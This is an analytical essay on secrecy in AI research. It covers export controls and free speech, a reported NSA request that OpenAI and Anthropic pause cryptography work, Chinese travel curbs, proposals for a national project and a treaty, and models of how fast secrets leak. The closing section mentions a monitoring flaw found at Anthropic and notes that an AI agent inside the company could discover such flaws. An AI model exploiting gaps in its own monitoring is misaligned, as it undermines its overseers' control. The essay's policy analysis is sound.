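American export rules exempt published information and *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. President Reagan set a similar general policy in 1985, directing agencies to classify federally funded fundamental research if they had to control it, and otherwise to leave it unrestricted as far as the law allowed.

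The exemption favours openness, which puts safety groups that withhold research at a disadvantage. Suppose the Commerce Department added a cheaper method of training models to its control list. A group could publish the method to the world without a licence, but a group that kept it private to avoid speeding up AI might need one to show it to a foreign colleague.

A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information without ending the exemption, so the report on OpenAI by the evaluator Transluce would probably qualify, but the unpublished transcripts that OpenAI shows Transluce's staff would not. If the control list ever covered those transcripts, an evaluator with a Chinese passport might be barred from reading them.

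The constitutional right to free speech also limits the government. American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. A safety group would seem to have an even stronger claim to publish a discovery it made without using government secrets. But the judge in the *Progressive* case forbade a magazine to print one person's own conclusions, so courts may rule differently if the subject is frightening enough.

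Courts have partly extended this protection to software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in the 1990s because the government required an export licence before he could publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code can be speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. No court appears to have decided whether a model's weights are speech. The claim looks weaker for weights because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read, whereas people write source code partly for other people to read.

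The right to free speech protects people who want to publish. OpenAI has no duty to publish its findings, so if it agrees to keep them secret, the government never has to defend a secrecy order in court.

### The request to OpenAI and Anthropic

The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

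VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

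The public learned about the discoveries on 2 December from two government notices. In its own notice, the NSA called them a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint notice, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

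In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not name the affected codes, but said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

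The companies did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. They defended testing models for this ability as good practice and cited an article against slowing legitimate research, so they were probably not keen to stop. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The evidence for the request therefore comes from anonymous sources, although two news organisations have described it. The NSA could also have asked for a pause in one subject without considering that to be slowing AI.

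No report mentions a legal order. Export rules already cover technology for building systems that defeat encryption, so the companies may have needed to be careful about which foreign staff saw an unpublished attack. But those rules restrict sharing a discovery, not making one.

A developer may still find it hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but does not name the models or the legal basis. If he is right, a company that ignored a request about cryptography would have to wonder how the agency would treat its next model. The NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s let authors appeal to a committee, but nobody has described a similar process for AI developers.

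### Whether a pause would help

The best reason for a pause is that thieves can't steal an attack that nobody has developed. The companies had already learned enough to warn people that some codes needed replacing. Finishing the attack would add little to that warning, and a working attack would be far more useful to a thief than a promising idea.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She accepts that researchers should disclose discoveries carefully, especially when people need time to replace a vulnerable system. But she thinks people can trust a code only because others have tried hard to break it and failed. She also doubts that a few companies or one country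 can contain a mathematical discovery, so she thinks a pause would not stop adversaries from making it themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument is common among cryptographers.

The case for a pause depends on how long it would last. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to replace the vulnerable codes in their own systems by mid-2027, and a pause until then might well protect them. Other organisations will take much longer. The US government's earlier target for its own systems was 2035, and another country would very probably find the weaknesses in nine years.

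A pause in one subject may also be hard to maintain while models improve at mathematics in general. The companies found the weaknesses by testing what new models could do, and a later model might find them for any customer who asked. This is presumably why both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used codes. Such safeguards could also obstruct a university cryptographer who has signed no agreement and wants to test a code for honest reasons.

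The NSA is probably the best-qualified part of the government to judge these findings. VandeHei thinks it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test leading models and handle an encryption crisis. But the NSA also breaks codes, which gives it a conflict of interest, because a weakness that only it and two companies understand would be very useful to it. Its public call to replace the vulnerable codes is evidence that it does not plan to exploit them, since a spy agency that did would have kept quiet.

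Secrecy about the findings also forces a bank that can't replace every system at once to trust the NSA's advice without knowing which codes are affected. Nothing suggests that any outside safety group has seen the findings. An evaluator such as METR could come across a finding by accident while reading an internal model's transcripts, and its contract with the developer would then matter more than any law on secrecy.

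### China's limits on travel

China has reportedly restricted foreign travel by some AI staff. Some AI engineers at private companies already had to tell the authorities about foreign trips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, and in 2025 officials advised leading founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that important staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*.

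Public rules followed on 15 September, when China began to allow exit bans on citizens it believes endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The latest reports date from the end of that month, when The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the limits had been extended to the spouses and children of people whose work the state considers vital to its security.

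Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, adds that some families need approval even for short trips. It stresses that the measures are not a complete ban and may not cover every restricted researcher's family. Officials reportedly plan to extend them to more people over time. According to the article, the September rules apply to people who have broken laws such as those on technology exports. The reported approval system also covers people not accused of breaking any law, so its legal basis is less clear.

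Travel limits can prevent some movement of staff and knowledge that employment contracts can't. A researcher who never leaves China can't take a job in California or explain in person to researchers there why a training run failed. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, on how both countries' controls affect the exchange of talent: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Papers and code can still cross the border.

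But the limits may also drive people away. Bloomberg's report in May suggested that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough for anyone to stop them. China would then lose their best working years, though it would keep the secrets of the engineers who stayed.

The travel limits are hard to defend as fair. Scientists at Los Alamos also lived under strict travel rules, but they had joined a wartime project. An engineer at Alibaba took a job at a company that sells cloud computing and may have had no reason to expect such rules. Spouses and children mostly know no secrets, and restricting them is presumably meant to ensure that the researcher comes home. The limits also hinder safety work if a DeepSeek researcher needs official permission to attend a workshop in London on preventing models from escaping.

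### A national AI project

Some people want the US government to take over the most advanced research, which would make nearly all of it classified. In 2024, after OpenAI dismissed him, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would run such a project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies could not protect their models or research from Chinese spies, and expected leading researchers to move into secure government facilities. That November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people.

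A national project would have security advantages. The government could check staff thoroughly, keep computers off the internet and limit what each person knows. Competing companies would no longer need to reveal their progress to attract investors. The project would also have more freedom to slow down, provided that no foreign project was close behind.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought opposed a single Western AI project in 2024, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that China would not wait while the United States raced for a decisive advantage, and could sabotage the project. The data centres would be too large to hide, so the project's leaders couldn't hope to keep its existence secret, as the Manhattan Project's leaders could.

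Outside safety groups would have three possible roles. In one, their staff could get clearances and continue as independent evaluators, but officials would decide what they published, and the limits on their writing could last for life. Under these rules, METR's public report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would probably have gone only to officials and a few members of Congress.

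Many staff could not get a clearance, because American clearances normally require citizenship. Apollo Research, which began in London, might lose much of its team this way. Groups excluded from the project could still study older public models, but they would know even less about the newest ones than they do now.

The project could also hire the evaluators. They would have more access than ever before, but their employer could reassign them if it disliked their findings. Physicists of I. I. Rabi's generation could return to their universities after the Second World War, whereas evaluators who left a small nonprofit might find that it had closed after losing most of its staff.

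### A treaty that limits research

MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement in November 2025 meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 required. They would put all but small collections of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

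Limits on computing power would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superhuman AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for spreading a training run over many small, hidden sites. An international technical body would define the banned subjects, and countries would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The proposal would impose on everyone a restraint similar to one MIRI once adopted, when it kept its own findings secret because it feared what others would do with them.

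The ban on research would depend heavily on researchers' willingness to report each other, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect an idea that begins on a whiteboard. It would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, where a treaty can't override the right to free speech. Congress could probably ban running a large experiment much more easily than publishing a theory.

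Evaluators would mostly benefit from the treaty. They could go on testing existing models, which would remain available, and the inspectorate would need people with their skills. Those who joined it would have legal powers that no contract with OpenAI gives them, though they would have to keep what they saw confidential. Interpretability researchers would have more to fear, because the technical body might restrict work they consider essential to safety if it decided that understanding how models work internally could lead to better training methods.

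The draft's authors acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The Manhattan Project's secrecy depended partly on the government paying for nearly all the work. AI development is mostly privately funded. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024. A government that wanted the same control would have to buy the companies, pass new laws or rely on requests like the NSA's. But private ownership may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because there are so few leading developers that an official can contact them all in an afternoon.

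AI expertise is spread around the world. About 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, according to a count Abiri cites. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreigners, including Fermi and Szilard, but many of them had fled enemy countries. Chinese researchers in California, by contrast, can go home to well-funded companies that want to hire them, and some might do so if an American project admitted only citizens.

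Secrecy in AI also has to protect a different kind of knowledge. Someone who stole a bomb design still had to build the bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outsiders quickly made many new versions of it. But weights are an identifiable file, so a company can lock them up, which it can't do with the ideas in researchers' heads.

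Civilian use of AI makes secrecy harder still. A government could hide the atomic bomb because it had no civilian use. AI developers earn money by selling access to their models, so competitors learn what is possible from every release. Companies also publish a great deal on purpose, and Abiri reports that developers openly released 65.7% of the large general-purpose models of 2023. Stopping open releases would take useful tools away from people who pose no danger.

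The strongest argument for the comparison is that AI, like the bomb, needs scarce and visible equipment. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and the largest data centres are easy to see from space. By Abiri's figures, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. A rival who learned a secret training method might not be able to use it on the same scale. Even the attack on encryption seems to need enormous computing power, so at present a thief could not carry it out with the mathematics alone.

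The strongest argument against relying on chip controls is that getting a given result takes less and less equipment. Abiri cites an estimate that matching GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. The cost of enriching uranium never fell that quickly. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival who has the right ideas, but each improvement in efficiency lets more people use those ideas with the chips they already own. Abiri argues that export controls may even encourage such improvements, citing DeepSeek, which trained a competitive model on restricted chips. Secrecy about efficient methods would slow the spread of these improvements. The methods are mostly unpatented, privately owned and known to hundreds of people who are free to change jobs.

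## How long AI research can be kept secret

If hundreds of people know how a developer trains its models cheaply, competitors will probably learn the method eventually, so the main question is how long that takes. Six months of secrecy may be worth a lot of money to a company with a product to launch, but it does little for someone who wants to keep a dangerous technique out of use permanently.

### Four ways a secret ends

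The most obvious way for secret research to get out is a leak. Someone who knows the secret discloses it, on purpose or by accident, or a spy steals it, as Soviet agents did at Los Alamos. Some leaks are closer to trades. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel companies and found that ten routinely exchanged secret know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a difficult problem would call someone at another company, who would usually help if the information was not vital to their own employer and the caller seemed likely to return the favour. AI researchers who meet at conferences have much the same reasons to help each other.

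Staff who change companies also take secrets with them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models. Ways to train models with less computing power therefore spread mainly through these moves.

Once a product is on sale, competitors can try to infer how it works from what the model is good at, how long it takes to answer and what it costs. They can also train their own model on its answers, a technique called *distillation*, which copies some of its ability without revealing the original method.

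Finally, no contract or security system can prevent someone else from making the same discovery and publishing it, as happened in 1940 while Louis Turner was holding back his plutonium paper.

These routes operate at the same time, so closing one may achieve little. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different people wait when a developer withholds an AI model. It adds together the yearly rates of the routes through which they could get a substitute. To use invented numbers, suppose a secret would take an average of four years to leak, two to leave with an employee, one for competitors to infer from a product and one for them to discover independently. The yearly rates are 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.75, so the secret lasts 1/2.75 years on average, or a little over four months. If the developer stopped every leak and every resignation, the total would fall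 to 2 and the secret would last six months on average.

This calculation assumes that the routes don't affect each other. In practice, a rumour that a method works can persuade competitors to look for it, which makes independent discovery faster.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same chance, p, of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak in t years is:

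1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

The expression (1 − p) is the chance that one person keeps the secret for one year. Raising it to the power Nt gives the chance that everybody keeps it for the whole period. Conjecture used similar reasoning to justify its short lists of people who could know a secret.

If p, each person's chance of leaking the secret in a given year, is 0.001, the chance of a leak within two years is about 10% for 50 people and 98% for 2,000. This value of p is only an illustration, and the result for a large group depends heavily on it.

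In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three real scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, bad forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. He wanted to show that a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing would soon come out. For each scandal, he took the number of people who might have known and the number of years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least 50%. His estimates of p ranged from about 0.000004 for PRISM to 0.000245 for the FBI.

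The table puts his lowest and highest estimates into the simple formula, for a period of two years.

| Yearly chance that each person leaks | 50 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 (illustration) | 10% | 98% |
| 0.000245 (FBI) | 2% | 62% |
| 0.000004 (PRISM) | 0.04% | 1.6% |

Grimes's own formula gives almost the same results for small groups, but the chance of exposure it gives for the first year never exceeds 63%, however many people know. For 2,000 people over two years, with p at 0.001, it gives 82% instead of 98%.

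In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader using the name nmrqip (2016) identified a worse problem. When the number of conspirators fell over time, Grimes's formula also lowered the chance that the secret had already come out, even though that chance can't fall over time. Grimes replaced the formula in a *Correction* that March. His main conclusions still held because they assumed a constant number of people.

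The data are a bigger weakness. Martin Robbins objected in the same online discussion that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one gave a value more than 50 times those of the other two. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, which may make people seem more likely to leak than they are. But Grimes also made leaks seem less likely by counting whole organisations, including all 30,000 staff of the NSA, when far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 knew, his estimate of p for that case should be about 100 times higher. There is no good way to tell which of these two errors is larger.

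Both formulas also assume that people leak independently, but colleagues influence each other. One person's dismissal may frighten the rest into silence or anger several of them into talking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody at a company would ever leak and a 50% chance that everyone has a p of 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of a leak among 2,000 people over two years is about 50% instead of 98%. A developer with unusually loyal staff may therefore keep secrets much better than the simple model predicts, and one with unhappy staff may do worse.

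The model also assumes that any leak ends the secret. Hagen notes that people often disbelieve or ignore leaks, and that many secrets need to last only until the plan has succeeded. A leak about AI research can also be incomplete. In November 2023, the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which was reportedly good at mathematics. The reports gave competitors a rough research direction but didn't explain how to build the system.

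### How long secrets have lasted

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, competitors knew about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year. A company whose product took three years to develop could therefore expect competitors to know about it well before the launch.

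*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how soon companies cited each other's work and found longer delays than Mansfield did. The most common delay averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a company has to use an idea and then publish something before it can cite the source, so it may have known about the idea for years. Citation delays therefore show when other companies have built on an idea, and Mansfield's figures are a better guide to when it stopped being secret.

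Some secrets last much longer than average. One of von Hippel's steel companies was the only one of its kind that could roll a particular shape, and it earned an extra $140 a ton from this for several years. It lost the advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

The history of public-key cryptography shows that even an organisation that keeps secrets well can lose its lead. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that public-key cryptography was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, essentially the system later called RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. Diffie and Hellman published the principle and a method like Williamson's in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman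 described RSA in 1977.

GCHQ was therefore ahead by about six years on the principle and by two to four years on the working methods. As far as anyone knows, nobody leaked the discoveries, and GCHQ did not reveal that it had made them until 1997, 20 years after others had made them too.

Leads in AI have recently been much shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It hid the model's raw chain of thought and published few details of the training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed a similar model that November. In January 2025 it released R1, including the model's weights and a paper on how it was trained. R1 did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. It came out about four months after o1-preview, though OpenAI had been working on the method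 for longer. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, so the two companies' work may not have been fully independent.

Comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gives a more regular measurement. In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It matched open models with closed ones that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was four months behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind Opus 4.5. In AISI's tests the year before, open models were six to ten months behind.

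The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's overall estimate of the gap between open-weight and frontier models in hacking as four to seven months, including tests on simulated computer networks. The gap outside hacking seems similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. The gap used to be less predictable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

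AISI warns that its result does not predict how far behind future open models will be. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a larger open model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

These figures measure how long an ability stays exclusive after release, which can differ from how long a method stays secret. Developers use new models internally before selling them, so a method may be many months old by the time the model is released. A competitor can also match a model's performance with a different method, without ever learning the original. Someone worried about hackers will care more about the ability, whereas a developer protecting a cheap way to train models will care more about the method.

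### When a short delay is worth having

A delay is most useful when somebody can finish something important before it ends. Suppose a developer gives a new model to selected security teams before releasing it to everyone. Commey points out that this gives them a real head start only if they deploy their protection before the public release and before serious attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. If the time each side needs follows an exponential distribution, the chance of this is:

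μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' yearly rate of deployment, λ is the attackers' yearly rate of finding a substitute and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95, so attackers need about 1.05 years on average. If defenders need six months on average, μ is 2, and a six-month head start works about 52% of the time. Extending the head start to a year raises this to 64%. Halving the time defenders need instead raises it to 74%. Helping people install protection faster may therefore be better than keeping the secret longer, and is probably easier.

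Withholding a model can also delay defenders longer than sophisticated attackers. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while volunteers who maintain a widely used program may have to wait. In Commey's baseline, defenders need 1.43 years to find a substitute, about four and a half months longer than sophisticated attackers. This difference alone does not justify releasing the model, because less capable criminals may have no substitute. A developer also can't take back the weights if releasing them turns out to be a mistake.

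A four-month lead can bring a competing developer enough sales and reputation to justify its cost. A lead this short also makes some employment restrictions look excessive. After a year-long non-compete, a Google DeepMind researcher may bring a new employer methods whose results open models matched months earlier.

A safety group that withholds a training method gains at most the time until someone else finds it. If that takes six months, the group has delayed one improvement by six months, and AI progress as a whole by less, unless all other progress depended on that improvement. Withholding the method is worthwhile if safety researchers or governments have a specific use for the time, such as finishing a test before the next model arrives. Otherwise, the same harm probably happens slightly later, and the group loses the benefits of publishing.

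### A flaw and a method

Secrecy works better for a specific fact than for a general method. For example, a software flaw is dangerous mainly until people install the fix. Only a few people need to know about it before then, and afterwards it is of little use to attackers.

A flaw needs to be kept secret for a much shorter time than a better way to train models, because the flaw can be fixed while the training method stays useful for years. A developer can profit from the method only by telling many employees about it and selling a product that shows it works. However, a flaw may leak faster because it can be described in a single message, while a competitor may need months and an experienced recruit to make a training method work.

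OpenAI and Anthropic reported encryption weaknesses in 2026. Knowledge of which codes are weak is specific and will matter less once people have replaced those codes, but the mathematical ability used to find the weaknesses is general.

Flaws in open-weight models are harder to handle than flaws in closed ones. A company that runs its own model can fix every copy at once, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. Old copies may still be dangerous years after the developer has corrected the model, so there is no safe date to publish details of the flaw.

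### Security by obscurity

Secrecy also hides faults from people who would report them. Computer security experts use the phrase *security by obscurity*, mostly as criticism, for trying to protect a system by hiding how it works. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should remain safe even if the enemy captured the whole system. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key much more easily than replace its code.

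In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since an attacker first has to work out what it does, but they object to relying on this. A determined attacker may find a flaw even if nobody has published it. Secrecy also means that fewer honest people are looking for the flaw and that engineers elsewhere can't learn from the mistake.

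This argument is strong for the systems that developers use to monitor their models. Anthropic's staff had apparently missed the monitoring flaw that METR found. An AI agent inside the company might have found it too, and keeping the design from the public would not have prevented that.

Publishing a monitoring system helps people to repair it. This argument for openness is much weaker for methods that make models more powerful, such as a cheaper way to train them, because publishing those mainly helps people to use them. Openness doesn't guarantee repairs either. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. A developer that can't count on either could get much of the benefit by showing its monitoring systems to a few qualified outsiders and paying them to look for faults.
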